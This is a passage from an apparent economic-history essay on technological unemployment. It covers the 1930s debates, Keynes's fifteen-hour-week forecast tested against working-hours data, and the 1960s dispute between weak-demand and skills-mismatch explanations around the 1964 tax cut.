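Weintraub's estimate of a year and a half assumed no recession, and a severe one began in 1929. With millions out of work, economists found it harder to believe that spending would move elsewhere. Slichter had argued in 1929 that unemployment was mainly a matter of wages and prices. By 1932 he considered labour-saving inventions the fundamental cause and slow-moving wages the obstacle to recovery. When machines become cheaper but wages stay the same, employers have more reason to replace workers. If the prices of goods also fall, labour becomes more expensive in real terms even though money wages have not risen. Slichter also objected that new techniques change the kinds of workers employers want, so displaced workers may be unable to fill the new jobs even if there are as many as were lost.

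Others concluded from the same facts that flexible wages would get displaced workers rehired. They reasoned that if unemployed workers accept lower pay, hiring them becomes profitable, and firms gradually replace their equipment with machinery suited to cheaper labour. Knut Wicksell had used much the same reasoning against Ricardo. According to Woirol, this view was the consensus among economists from 1933 to 1940.

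In the one-industry formula, if productivity doubles and the elasticity is 0.5, the wage must fall by half to keep all 100 workers in the industry. A smaller cut may be enough if some of them can move to other trades.

Neisser thought this argument was stronger than the purchasing-power argument because its conclusion was more limited. It ruled out technological unemployment only in a long-run equilibrium, after firms had finished adjusting their size and equipment and all prices and interest rates had settled. It therefore could not show when a particular worker could expect a job, and Neisser denied that the theory gave a clear answer even under its own assumptions.

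Alfred Kähler, who worked in the same research group in Kiel as Neisser, thought the main obstacle to rehiring was a shortage of equipment. Gehrke (1998), in *Alfred Kähler's Die Theorie der Arbeiterfreisetzung durch die Maschine*, reconstructs the model from Kähler's 1933 dissertation, an economy of 1,000 workers that makes coal and iron, machines, buildings and food. A new method cuts the labour needed per machine from 0.4 units to about 0.17, but uses more iron, coal and machinery. Some workers lose their jobs while the machine makers earn extra profits. If the owners save and invest those profits, they eventually build enough equipment to employ everyone again. The outcome depends on investment, which had collapsed in the Depression. Kähler observed that both sides in the long controversy accepted some short-run unemployment and eventual rehiring, and disagreed over how fast and under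 what conditions workers would be rehired.

To many people outside the economics profession, the 1930s looked like proof that machines had destroyed jobs. Alexopoulos and Cohen (2009), in *The Media is the Measure*, counted *New York Times* articles that used the phrase "technological unemployment" and found 13 in the 1920s and 355 in the 1930s. Franklin Roosevelt told reporters in 1935 that even a return to 1929 output would provide jobs for only about 80 per cent of the unemployed, because mechanisation had made industry so much more efficient. Harry Hopkins, who ran the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the government's main work-relief programme, sponsored a national research project on the subject, and the WPA appointed Weintraub to direct it (WPA, 1937).

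Roosevelt's arithmetic may have been right, since the same output needs fewer workers if output per worker rises for six years. But output did not have to stop at its 1929 level, and the same growth in productivity in the 1920s had accompanied a boom. His figure showed how far output would have to rise to restore full employment, but not whether machines or weak spending had kept output from rising.

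The other evidence from the time suggests that machines played a smaller role. The 1930 census asked the 2.4 million people it found out of a job and looking for work why they were unemployed. Only 4.2 per cent gave reasons that the census classed as industrial policy, a category that included the introduction of machines. Jerome warned that this figure was probably too low, because over a third of people gave vague answers such as "no work" and many could not know why their employer had dismissed them.

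The pattern across industries is more persuasive. The Committee on Economic Security, which planned the American social security system, reported that in July 1934 unemployment was 64.9 per cent in construction and 27.4 per cent in manufacturing. Productivity had risen rapidly in factories, yet unemployment was worst in construction, which depends heavily on people's willingness to invest. The figures were rough estimates from the American Federation of Labor, but the gap is too large to blame on poor counting.

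The price-flexibility argument also had consequences for policy. Roosevelt's National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let firms form cartels and strengthened workers' bargaining power. Alexopoulos and Cohen describe a modern dispute over its effects. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argue that the act slowed the recovery by pushing prices and wages away from competitive levels. Gauti Eggertsson argues that if prices adjusted slowly, the economy was in deflation and interest rates could fall no further, the same policy may have been the best available. On a similar question in 1925, Lederer thought wages had to fall in a depression, but he welcomed union resistance because wages that fell too fast would reduce spending on consumer goods and make the depression worse.

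### Later studies of the same decades

Economists in the 1930s lacked a way to separate the effect of a machine from everything else happening at the time. Morin (2016), in *The labour market consequences of technology adoption*, found one by comparing concrete plants across American states. Electricity was initially more expensive in states that relied on coal than in states with hydroelectric dams, but its price then fell faster in the coal states because coal technology was still improving, which gave plants there a stronger incentive to electrify. Concrete suits this comparison because it is heavy and hardens quickly, so plants locate near their customers rather than near cheap power.

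Where electricity became cheaper, concrete plants used more electrical machinery per worker and produced more per worker. They cut their prices, but their output did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and they shed labour. Demand for concrete was evidently inelastic, as in the first row of the table above. Cheaper electricity explains 15 per cent of the fall in the industry's employment. Job losses were greater in counties where the Depression was more severe, so mechanisation and weak demand seem to have worsened each other's effect on jobs. Morin notes that consumers might have spent more in other industries as concrete got cheaper, which a study of one industry cannot detect.

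*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024) comes closer to testing the whole purchasing-power argument because it tracks employment outside the automated trade. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching in over half of the American network. Cities changed over at different times, so the study could compare young women's job prospects in cities that had automated and cities that had not. Automation eliminated most operating jobs, but women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job. Growth in clerical and service work, some of it in new occupations, made up for the loss.

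The women who were already operators fared worse. Using linked individual census records, Feigenbaum and Gross found that ten years later these women were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working. The purchasing-power argument holds here for a generation, but not for many of the people whose jobs the machine replaced. Lubin's survey had suggested this in 1928, but it had no comparison group.

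AT&T also adopted mechanical switching slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that inventors had produced the technology in the 1880s, but the company began its decades-long programme to install it only in the late 1910s. A faster changeover would have given clerical work less time to grow.

Alexopoulos and Cohen studied the whole economy from 1909 to 1949. They measured innovation by the number of new technology books that the Library of Congress recorded each year, reasoning that publishers bring out manuals when a technology reaches the market. More new titles were followed by higher employment in the short and medium run, mainly because of electrical and automotive technology. Other technologies had little or no effect. Leaving out the unusual years from 1934 to 1939 did not change the result much.

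Publishers may also issue more technical books when they expect business to be good, which could make innovation look better for employment than it was. For the period after 1945, Alexopoulos and Cohen cite two groups of researchers who used the same basic method but got opposite answers on whether new technology reduces hours of work at first. The two groups made different assumptions about how hours worked behave in the long run. In models where prices adjust slowly, the answer also depends on the central bank, since innovation need not reduce employment if the bank lets spending grow to match the economy's greater capacity.

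### How the debate ended

Neisser had warned in 1942 against using national unemployment figures to settle the question. High unemployment in 1933 did not prove that machines had caused it, any more than low unemployment would have proved that they caused none. He compared this mistake to rejecting the law of gravity because few people are seen falling towards the centre of the earth. A fair test would have to hold constant everything that affects employment independently of technology. His preliminary research suggested to him that popular opinion vastly exaggerated technological unemployment, partly because other forces had kept creating jobs.

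He still concluded on theoretical grounds that no known mechanism would secure rehiring "in any situation". He saw a race between technical progress, which displaces workers, and investment, which reabsorbs them, and economic theory could not determine the outcome. Over the next few years Oscar Lange, Everett Hagen and others reached a similar position using the ideas of John Maynard Keynes, who had shown how an economy could settle at less than full employment because total spending was too low. Keynes himself had predicted in 1930 that technological unemployment would be temporary.

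Bakvis points out a difference between Neisser and Keynes that matters for policy. The unemployment Keynes described comes from a lack of spending, so a government can cure it by spending more. Neisser was concerned with unemployment that develops more slowly, over long periods, and thought raising demand could relieve it only temporarily. If Neisser was right, a country could follow Keynes's advice and still see unemployment return as machines improved faster than investment grew.

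The Second World War brought full employment before economists had resolved the argument, and Keynesian ideas persuaded many people that governments could maintain it in peacetime. The phrase "technological unemployment" appeared in 355 *New York Times* articles in the 1930s and 63 in the 1940s. By the early 1950s, Woirol writes, economists were as confident as they had been in the late 1920s. By Neisser's standard, though, wartime employment was not evidence against him, because the armed forces and military production had absorbed millions of workers regardless of the effects of mechanization. Bakvis reviewed the newer literature in 1973 and found that economists still could not rule out a persistent pool of workers displaced by technology.

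## Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week

In his short essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that technological unemployment would be temporary, but he wrote mostly about what would follow it. He forecast that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and suggested that people would by then work about three hours a day, or fifteen a week. Britain reached his range for living standards decades early, but no country is close to a fifteen-hour week.

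Keynes first gave the essay as a talk in 1928, mostly to student societies, and revised it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, as Pecchi and Piga explain in *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), a collection of economists' responses to it. His reasoning combines a calculation about growth with an assumption about what richer people want, which gives it the structure of a model, though the essay contains no formal one.

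### The growth calculation

Living standards quadruple in a century if they grow by 1.4 per cent a year, and increase eightfold if they grow by 2.1 per cent. Keynes expected capital to grow by about 2 per cent a year and technical efficiency by more than 1 per cent, but did not explain how he combined the two. Economists now usually give capital a weight of about a third, its rough share of national income. With that weight and a stable population, his figures imply growth of about 1.7 per cent a year, which multiplies income per person by 5.2 in a century.

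Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that British GDP per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level, although Britain had grown more slowly than most other advanced economies. In Pecchi and Piga's collection, Fabrizio Zilibotti calculated that average income per person across up to 127 countries grew by 2.9 per cent a year between 1950 and 2000, a fourfold rise in half the time Keynes allowed. But the gains were very uneven. In 2000, average income in sub-Saharan Africa was about 6 per cent of the rich countries' average, and several contributors to the collection criticised Keynes for ignoring distribution.

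Keynes assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has since roughly quadrupled. Living standards in the rich countries rose as he expected anyway, so neither condition was necessary for that growth. His forecast of a shorter working week depended on his assumption about wants.

### How hours respond to higher pay

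Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative ones, which we feel only because satisfying them makes us superior to others. He conceded that relative needs might have no limit, but thought that people would soon satisfy their absolute needs and turn to other things. Robert Heilbroner asserted a similar limit on wants in the 1960s. Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week as a way of sharing out the remaining work because he expected most people to be unhappy with nothing to do, not because he thought they would need to work that long.

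In economic theory, a higher wage has two opposing effects on hours. It makes workers richer, so they can take more time off (the income effect). But they also give up more pay for each hour off, which encourages them to work more (the substitution effect). Keynes's forecast required the income effect to be much stronger.

Suppose someone works *h* hours at an hourly wage *w* and spends all of it, so that spending is *wh*. The value of an extra pound falls as spending rises, and is *(wh)^(−σ)*, where a higher *σ* means that it falls faster. Each extra hour is also more tiring than the last, with a burden of *ψh*, where *ψ* is a constant. The person works until the pay from one more hour is worth exactly its burden:

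*w × (wh)^(−σ) = ψh*

Solving for hours gives

*h = constant × w^(−ν)*, where *ν = (σ − 1)/(σ + 1)*

*ν* is the percentage fall in hours when the wage rises by one per cent. If *σ* is 1, doubling the wage halves the value of a pound, so the two effects cancel, hours do not change and *ν* is zero. If *σ* is above 1, the value of a pound more than halves and people work less.

British men worked an average of about 48 hours a week in 1931. For that to fall to 15 hours, *ν* must be 0.56 if hourly pay rises eightfold and 0.84 if it rises fourfold. Keynes may instead have meant that yearly income would rise fourfold to eightfold after people had cut their hours. Hourly pay would then have to rise 13-fold to 26-fold, and *ν* would be between 0.36 and 0.46.

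Estimates from long-run data are much lower. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) found that hours worked per person in 25 countries had fallen by a little under half a per cent a year since 1870. With productivity growing by about 2 per cent a year, that gives a *ν* of about 0.2. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimated a *ν* of about 0.15 from data for the whole world since 1800. The table shows the working week that each value implies, starting from 48 hours.

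| Value of *ν* | Where it comes from | Hours if pay rises fourfold | Hours if pay rises eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The two effects cancel | 48 | 48 |
| 0.15 | Andreescu and colleagues | 39 | 35 |
| 0.2 | Boppart and Krusell | 36 | 32 |
| 0.56 | Needed for 15 hours if pay rises eightfold | 22 | 15 |
| 0.84 | Needed for 15 hours if pay rises fourfold | 15 | 8 |

Boppart and Krusell conclude that Keynes was right that working hours would fall but greatly overestimated how much. If hours fall by 0.4 per cent a year, a 48-hour week takes about 290 years to become a 15-hour one. Zilibotti reports that hours per worker in Europe and the United States fell by almost 30 per cent between 1870 and 1930. Even at that pace, a 48-hour week would have fallen only to about 27 hours after a century.

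The estimates are uncertain, partly because records of working hours in the nineteenth century are patchy. Productivity is output divided by hours, so if historians overestimate the hours worked in some period, they also underestimate its productivity. Such errors make the link between high productivity and short hours look stronger than it is.

Andreescu and colleagues also doubt that *ν* measures what workers want. They point out that workers rarely choose their own hours, and that the main reductions came between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and workers' parties were gaining strength. Their estimate of *ν* is smaller for the years after 1980, when unions were declining. They therefore call *ν* a "political" elasticity. If they are right, economists cannot use it to predict the working week without also predicting labour law and union strength.

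### Which hours to count

How wrong Keynes looks depends on whose time we count and over what period. Crafts compared British men in 1931 and 2011 on several measures. He allowed eight hours a day for sleep, which leaves 112 waking hours a week. In 1931 men had about 64 of these hours for leisure and unpaid work at home, such as cooking and repairs. A 15-hour week would have given them 97.

| Measure, British men | Implied by Keynes's forecast | Actual by 2011 |
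|---|---|---|
| Paid work per year (2,500 hours in 1931) | 780 hours | 1,840 hours |
| Weekly leisure and home production before retirement | +52% | +20% |
| Expected lifetime leisure and home production at age 20 | +53% | +58% |
| Expected lifetime leisure alone at age 20 | +56.5% | +42% |

The lifetime figures look better for Keynes because of retirement. A 20-year-old man could expect fewer than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Keynes made no forecast about work over a whole lifetime, so Crafts constructed one from what informed people believed in the 1930s. He assumed that Keynes would have expected men to retire at 65 and old people to live little longer than they already did.

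The 58 per cent rise is weak support for Keynes's theory, because about three-quarters of the extra retirement came from men living longer, which his theory does not cover. The share of waking life that men spent in paid work is a fairer test. It fell from 38.5 per cent to 22.8 per cent, about three-fifths of the way to the constructed forecast of 12 per cent, with nineteen years still to go.

Leisure alone rose by less than the forecast because men took on more housework as their wives took jobs. About 10 per cent of married women in Britain were employed in 1931, compared with 49 per cent in 1971. Crafts had no direct data on men's housework in 1931 and assumed that it was half the 1971 level. Under other assumptions, the estimated rise in leisure was between 37 and 48 per cent, still short of the forecast.

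Gethin and Saez (2026) report in *How Much Does the World Work?* that American men and women aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours of paid work a week in 1900 and average almost the same today. Men's hours fell, and women's rose by about as much. On this measure, people of working age have taken almost none of the gains from growth as shorter hours. Most of the reduction in hours has been among the young, who stay in school longer, and the old, who now have pensions.

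The lowest figure comes from averaging paid work over everyone of working age, including students. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024) puts this average at 19.6 hours a week in the UK around 2010. This seems close to fifteen, and Keynes did want the remaining work shared as widely as possible, but the same average for 1931 would also have been far below 48 hours because so few married women had jobs. For people in work, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a range of about 1,330 to over 2,200 hours a year in 2024 across the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Even the lowest is about 26 hours a week.

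### Why people still work long hours

In Pecchi and Piga's collection, Robert Frank and Benjamin Friedman think that Keynes underestimated new products. They accept that people can get enough of any one thing, but argue that companies keep inventing others, such as air conditioners and home computers. Bessen's example of cotton cloth fits this account, since Americans' total spending kept growing after they had enough cloth. Keynes was wrong to extend the limits on particular wants to all wants together.

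Keynes himself had named another explanation, which is status. If people want a better house than their neighbours have, everyone can work longer without anyone getting ahead. Frank adds that this can happen without any rivalry, because people judge quality by comparison with what others own. A worker then falls behind if he cuts his hours alone, but not if the whole country cuts them together. This could explain why hours have tended to fall through laws and union agreements.

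Inequality could lengthen hours by leaving many people too poor to stop. Richard Freeman, also in the Pecchi and Piga book, argues instead that wide pay gaps give ambitious workers more to gain from long hours. Freeman's explanation fits the evidence better. Highly educated men in Britain, who are generally better paid, did slightly more paid work in 2014 than in 1974, while the least educated did less, and by 2014 the highly educated were working longer hours than the least educated. Similarly, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos found in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* that better-paid workers work shorter hours in most countries, but not in the richest.

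Freeman also thinks Keynes underestimated how much people enjoy their jobs, which would help explain why educated people work long hours. But enjoyment is hard to measure, and it doesn't obviously explain why hours differ so much between rich countries.

Crafts offers an explanation that earlier writers had neglected. Longer retirements cost more, so people have to earn more while they are working. He estimates that a man retiring at 65 in 2011 needed 1.6 times the savings of one in 1931 to support the same yearly spending. But this can explain only a small part of the gap. On his figures, a man aged 20 could expect to live 47 more years in 1931, 42 of them in the workforce, and 59 more years in 2011, 43 of them in the workforce. A man who spread his earnings evenly over his life and earned no interest would need to work about 24 per cent more each year than in 1931 to spend the same amount,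 which turns a 15-hour week into one of about 19 hours.

Gary Becker and Luis Rayo trace Keynes's mistake to the people he was observing. English gentlemen lived on land and investments, so becoming richer gave them more reason to take time off without increasing the income they lost by doing so. Most people who have become richer since then have done so through higher wages, so they lose more pay for each hour they take off. This challenges the forecast's critical assumption, because the same income can lead to different hours depending on its source. As evidence, Becker and Rayo mention hearsay that citizens of some Gulf states, who live largely on oil revenue, work three or four hours a day, which is close to Keynes's figure.

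None of these explanations easily accounts for the difference between Europe and the United States. In the mid-1970s British, French and German people worked 5 to 10 per cent more than Americans. By the end of the century they worked only 70 to 75 per cent as much, according to figures that Zilibotti cites. Output per hour rose by 83 per cent in France between 1970 and 2000 and by 38 per cent in the United States, so the French had a larger gain to divide between income and leisure. But Americans also got richer, and they did not take more time off.

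Edward Prescott attributed the difference to Europe's higher taxes on labour, which reduce the reward for extra work. Gethin and Saez found that people work less in countries with higher labour taxes, but that the link disappears once they account for labour regulation and the spread of formal jobs. They give more weight to limits on working time, overtime rules and paid leave. Their comparison cannot rule out that voters who already wanted more leisure chose those rules. Still, growth alone has not reliably shortened the working week, and a government that wanted a shorter one would have had little reason to wait for growth to bring it about.

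## The 1960s dispute over weak demand and mismatched skills

Keynes had imagined a distant time when there would be little work left to do, and around 1960 many Americans suspected that unemployment meant it had come early. The jobless rate averaged 4 per cent from 1947 to 1953 and 5.5 per cent from 1954 to 1963, according to Robert Solow's lectures on the subject, which appear in the U.S. Congress' hearings volume *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965). The rate stayed high even when business was good, and automatic machinery was spreading over the same years. Most economists had believed since the late 1940s that governments could keep people in work by managing total spending, and they had to decide whether automation had made that advice obsolete.

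Walter Heller, who chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, thought the advice still held. His Council blamed unemployment on "fiscal drag". When incomes grow, a progressive tax system takes a rising share of them, and if the government doesn't spend the extra revenue, total spending will be too low to give everyone a job. The Council recommended a large tax cut.

His most persistent critic was Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University. Killingsworth (1979), in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, looked back on his argument that the decline of farming and the growth of education, health care and research had "twisted" the demand for labour from poorly educated to well-educated workers faster than the workforce could adapt. He accepted that fiscal drag was real and supported the tax cut, but compared the cut to a one-legged ladder.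 He expected the extra spending to run into shortages of educated workers before it reached the people who most needed jobs.

### What each model predicts

Suppose there are 100 workers, 60 who finished high school and 40 who did not, which is close to the American split in 1965. There is enough spending to support 94 jobs.

In the weak-demand model, anyone can do any job, but employers prefer educated workers and hire them first. All 60 educated workers have jobs, as do 34 of the 40 less educated workers, so the unemployment rate among the less educated is 15 per cent. If a tax cut raises spending enough to create two more jobs, employers have to fill them with less educated workers. Total unemployment falls from 6 per cent to 4, and the rate among the less educated falls from 15 per cent to 10.

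In the mismatch model, firms need educated and other workers in a fixed ratio, which automation has changed. For every 60 educated workers, firms used to need 40 others and can now use only 35. In a workforce of 60 educated workers and 40 others, five of the others are therefore unemployed even when all the educated workers have jobs. If 94 of the 100 have jobs, a tax cut can create one more job, but not two. After that, firms with extra orders can only bid against each other for the same educated workers.

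| After the tax cut | Weak demand | Mismatched skills |
|---|---|---|
| Total unemployment | Falls from 6% to 4% | Falls from 6% to 5%, then stops |
| Unemployment among the less educated | Falls from 15% to 10% | Falls from about 13% to 12.5% |
| Vacancies | Employers fill them from the queue | Pile up in jobs for educated workers |
| Wages | Rise little until the queue is short | Educated workers' pay pulls ahead |
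| Prices | Fairly steady until unemployment nears 4% | Start rising at about 5% |

The critical assumption is how easily employers can substitute one kind of worker for another. The elasticity of substitution between the two groups is unlimited in the weak-demand model and zero in the mismatch model, and the truth must lie between. Heller's Council argued that shortages would correct themselves, because employers would train more people and workers would have more reason to learn. Killingsworth cited field studies that found that workers often knew little about other jobs, that few could move easily, and that employers almost never redesigned jobs in peacetime to suit the people available. Both could be right over different periods, since a shortage may last a year but disappear within ten.

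### The evidence before the tax cut

In 1961 a staff study for Congress's Joint Economic Committee, written mainly by Edward Kalachek, tried to settle the question with existing data. It used data from 1948 to 1957 to estimate how much unemployment each occupation and industry should have at a given national rate. Most of the groups that seemed vulnerable to technology had less unemployment than expected. Killingsworth complained that the study tested a claim nobody had made, that structural unemployment had suddenly surged in 1957 while demand was adequate. His complaint about the wording was fair, but a strong twist in labor demand should still have left some trace in the vulnerable groups. His better objection was that broad occupational categories are a poor guide to workers' education.

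Solow cited Denmark, where people in the 1950s called unemployment "structural" and the government's training schemes had little success. Then the terms of trade improved, the government eased monetary policy, and output grew by 5 to 6 per cent a year. Between spring 1957 and autumn 1962, unemployment fell from 7.8 to 1.5 per cent overall and from 13.5 to 2.6 per cent among unskilled workers, though they were still 1.7 times as likely as the average worker to be unemployed. Solow also cited Australia, where talk of hard-core unemployment died away after a similar recovery in 1962 and 1963. These cases show that observers can easily mistake weak demand for mismatched skills, because a slump hits the least skilled hardest, but they cannot show that Americans were making the same mistake.

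### The tax cut of 1964

The Council estimated that output was about $30 billion a year below its potential. A $10 billion tax cut could close this gap if people spent three-quarters of every extra dollar, since one person's spending becomes another's income and the successive rounds of spending would add up to $30 billion. But the Council had defined potential output as what the economy would produce at 4 per cent unemployment, so in making this estimate it assumed that 4 per cent was attainable, which was the point in dispute.

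Both sides made their forecasts before the tax cut was enacted. Heller told a Senate subcommittee in October 1963 that the cut would raise demand enough to bring unemployment down to 4 per cent, and that unemployment would fall most in the groups where it was highest, including teenagers, black workers and the less skilled. Killingsworth told the same subcommittee that autumn that unemployment might fall to a little below 5 per cent, with those groups gaining least.

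The tax cut took effect in March 1964 and was worth about $13 billion a year. By the first quarter of 1965, unemployment had fallen only from 5.4 to 4.8 per cent. The teenage rate was still 14.5 per cent, and the rate for black workers had risen from 205 to 210 per cent of the white rate. Killingsworth presented these figures at congressional hearings in April 1965 as evidence that the Council's forecast had failed. Nat Weinberg of the United Automobile Workers replied that the number of employed nonfarm labourers had risen by almost 9 per cent in the year, compared with 2.4 per cent for all workers. The two sets of figures are compatible if the new jobs drew more people into looking for work.

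The data for the second year, 1965, supported Heller much better. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent at the end of the year. Over the year, the rate fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent for people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 per cent for high-school graduates, and from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent for college graduates. Unemployment reached 3.3 per cent in early 1969 and averaged about 3.5 per cent that year. Many economists, including four presidents of the American Economic Association by Killingsworth's count, took this as proof that the structural argument had been wrong.

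### Killingsworth's reply

Killingsworth answered that the tax cut was not the only thing that had changed. By his estimate, three other changes had lowered the reported rate by 1.6 percentage points by 1969:

- The Vietnam War accounted for 0.9 points, because the military took young men out of the civilian labour force and others enrolled in college.
- From 1965 the government counted people in certain training and work programmes as employed, though it had counted people in similar programmes in the 1930s as unemployed. With the growth of those programmes, this accounted for 0.5 points.
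- Further changes of definition in 1967 accounted for 0.2 points, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Unemployment had fallen by 2.1 points, so he credited these changes with about three-quarters of the drop. He argued that without them the rate would have stopped at about 4.9 per cent, as he had forecast in 1963.

His arithmetic is correct, and the changes of definition are hard to dispute. The 0.9 points for the war are less certain. In 1969 they amounted to roughly 700,000 people, and adding them back assumes that employers would not have created jobs for them if they had stayed in the labour force. In a boom, many would probably have found work. The timing also weakens his case. Even adding back the full 0.5 points for work programmes at the end of 1965 gives a rate of only 4.6 per cent. To reach 4.9, the war would already have had to remove many men from the labour force.

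He also noted that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries. This weakens the case for the tax cut but supports the weak-demand model, because military orders also add to demand. The Council had predicted early in 1965 that unemployment would average about 5 per cent that year, so the faster fall suggests that something besides the tax cut was adding to demand.

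The record on inflation also fits both models. Prachowny (2000) found in *The Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cut* that the tax cut closed the output gap, as intended, but that the Council then let the economy overheat. When output passed its potential, the Council raised its estimate of potential growth from 3.5 to 3.75 and then 4 per cent a year instead of advising restraint. Inflation reached about 3.7 per cent in late 1966, and Congress did not pass a tax increase until 1968. With hindsight, Prachowny thinks a target of 5 to 6 per cent unemployment would have been safer than 4. Killingsworth had warned of inflation before unemployment reached 4 per cent, but prices can rise because spending exceeds capacity everywhere, even if educated workers are not especially scarce.

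Vacancies and pay by level of education would have separated the two explanations much better, but no reliable national vacancy figures existed. Otto Eckstein, a member of the Council, told the hearings that unfilled jobs at public employment offices had fallen in 1964, mainly because there were fewer for professionals. A shortage of educated workers should have had the opposite effect. Killingsworth cited record factory overtime, complaints from machine-tool makers and pilot surveys in a few local labour markets. Eckstein answered the complaints well by pointing out that every employer would like better workers at the present wage, so a vacancy means little unless we know the pay on offer.

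Killingsworth's strongest evidence is his report that employment of less educated men fell between 1965 and 1969, during a war boom. Some of this decline was bound to happen, because older workers with little schooling were retiring and better-educated ones were replacing them. The share of the labour force with eight years of schooling or less had dropped from 38 per cent in 1952 to 23 per cent in 1965. But the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can also fall because discouraged men stop looking. Killingsworth had estimated in 1965 that the true unemployment rate for black workers was about three times the white rate, while official figures put it at twice. The boom therefore refuted the strong claim that extra spending could no longer create many jobs for the unskilled, but it did not settle whether demand was shifting against them more slowly.

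### Policies built on the two models

In a May 1961 speech quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Kennedy asked Congress to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years. Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in 1962. Some 58,000 people completed training under the act in 1964, equal to 1.5 per cent of the average number unemployed. Sweden, by comparison, aimed to retrain about half of its unemployed every year. Congress gave the programme about $130 million, while the Council of Economic Advisers was asking for a tax cut a hundred times as large.

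The example of 100 workers shows why the two sides valued training so differently. In the weak-demand model there are 94 jobs however many people are trained, so a newly trained worker can only take a job that someone else would have had. Weinberg made this point at the hearings when he said that retraining might only turn unskilled unemployed people into semiskilled ones. In the mismatch model, provided there is enough spending, educating one person from the less educated group creates a job for that person and, on average, 0.6 of a job for someone else. Training one person therefore cuts unemployment from 5 per cent to 3.4, and training three almost eliminates it.

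Each diagnosis also suited people who had other reasons to favour its remedy. Solow observed that opponents of Keynesian policy used the structural argument to explain unemployment without accepting tax cuts or public spending. TIME's *The Economy* reported that William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, took the structural view and warned that a massive stimulus would bring inflation. But Killingsworth wanted more government action, including a large programme to hire poor people as aides in schools and social services.

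Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964 to investigate the fears about machines. Its members included union leaders and the head of IBM, but only two economists, as The New York Review of Books pointed out. One of them was Solow, who had already argued publicly for the weak-demand view.

The Commission published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966, when unemployment was about 4 per cent. It blamed the earlier unemployment on slow growth of demand, and summed up its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It reasoned that unemployment rises unless output grows as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. The Commission expected productivity to grow by 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent, with hours falling by perhaps 0.4 per cent, so output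 had to grow by more than 4 per cent a year to keep unemployment from rising. The American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 per cent a year for long.

This arithmetic holds whichever model is right, because a shortage of skilled workers could also keep output from growing. To identify the cause, the Commission relied on what had happened since the tax cut, especially the large gains for the least educated in 1965. It wrote before the war had fully affected the figures. It admitted that it could not say with confidence whether demand for educated people was outrunning supply.

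Its recommendations nevertheless drew on both diagnoses. It wanted the government to keep total demand high and bring unemployment down to 3.5 per cent or less by the start of 1967. For people who would struggle to find work even in a boom, it proposed that the government act as employer of last resort, starting with 500,000 public-service jobs at a cost of about $2 billion. It also recommended 14 years of free public education, a national computer system to match workers with jobs, a permanent programme to help families who had to move for work, and a minimum family income.

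The Commission warned that if black and other nonwhite workers' share of each occupation stayed at its 1964 level, their unemployment rate would be more than five times the national rate by 1975. In July 1978 unemployment was 5.7 per cent, almost exactly its level when Heller spoke in 1963. By then the Council's new chairman was telling reporters that policy had to aim at specific structural problems, and spending on manpower programmes had reached about $12 billion a year. Killingsworth welcomed the change but conceded that high unemployment in the 1970s did not by itself prove him right.

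### Wiener and the Triple Revolution

Other warnings about automation went much further than Killingsworth's. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He expected unemployment far worse than in the 1930s. In 1949 he had written to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, who later sat on the Commission.

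In March 1964, the month the tax cut took effect, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Johnson a memorandum. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerald Piel and the economist Robert Theobald had prepared it. The three revolutions were in automation, weapons and civil rights. The committee argued that computers and self-regulating machines could produce almost without limit while needing ever less labour, so jobs could no longer be the main way of distributing income. It therefore asked for a right to an adequate income for everyone. Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* criticised this demand.

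Neither Wiener nor the committee offered a theorem, with a conclusion derived from stated assumptions. Herbert Simon did in 1966, when he answered Robert Heilbroner with a proof that automation raises wages. Wiener came closest, reasoning that a worker cannot for long charge more than a machine that does the same job. But that leads to mass unemployment only if displaced workers have no other work to go to, and in the 1960s most of them had other work.

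The committee's claim about productivity was easier to check. Solow found that output per hour in manufacturing had risen only slightly faster since the war than before it, with no clear break in the trend, and that people in rich countries were still spending about the same share of their incomes as ever. The Commission found a real acceleration, but one far short of production without limit. It reported that productivity growth in the whole private economy had risen from 2 per cent a year before 1947 to 3.2 per cent afterwards, or from 2 to 2.5 per cent without agriculture.

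Yet the Commission also asked Congress to study a minimum income, in the form of a negative income tax that would pay people who earned too little to owe tax. It thought that some people would always be unable to work and that the country had become rich enough to support them, but it did not expect jobs to disappear.

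## Simon's proof that automation raises wages

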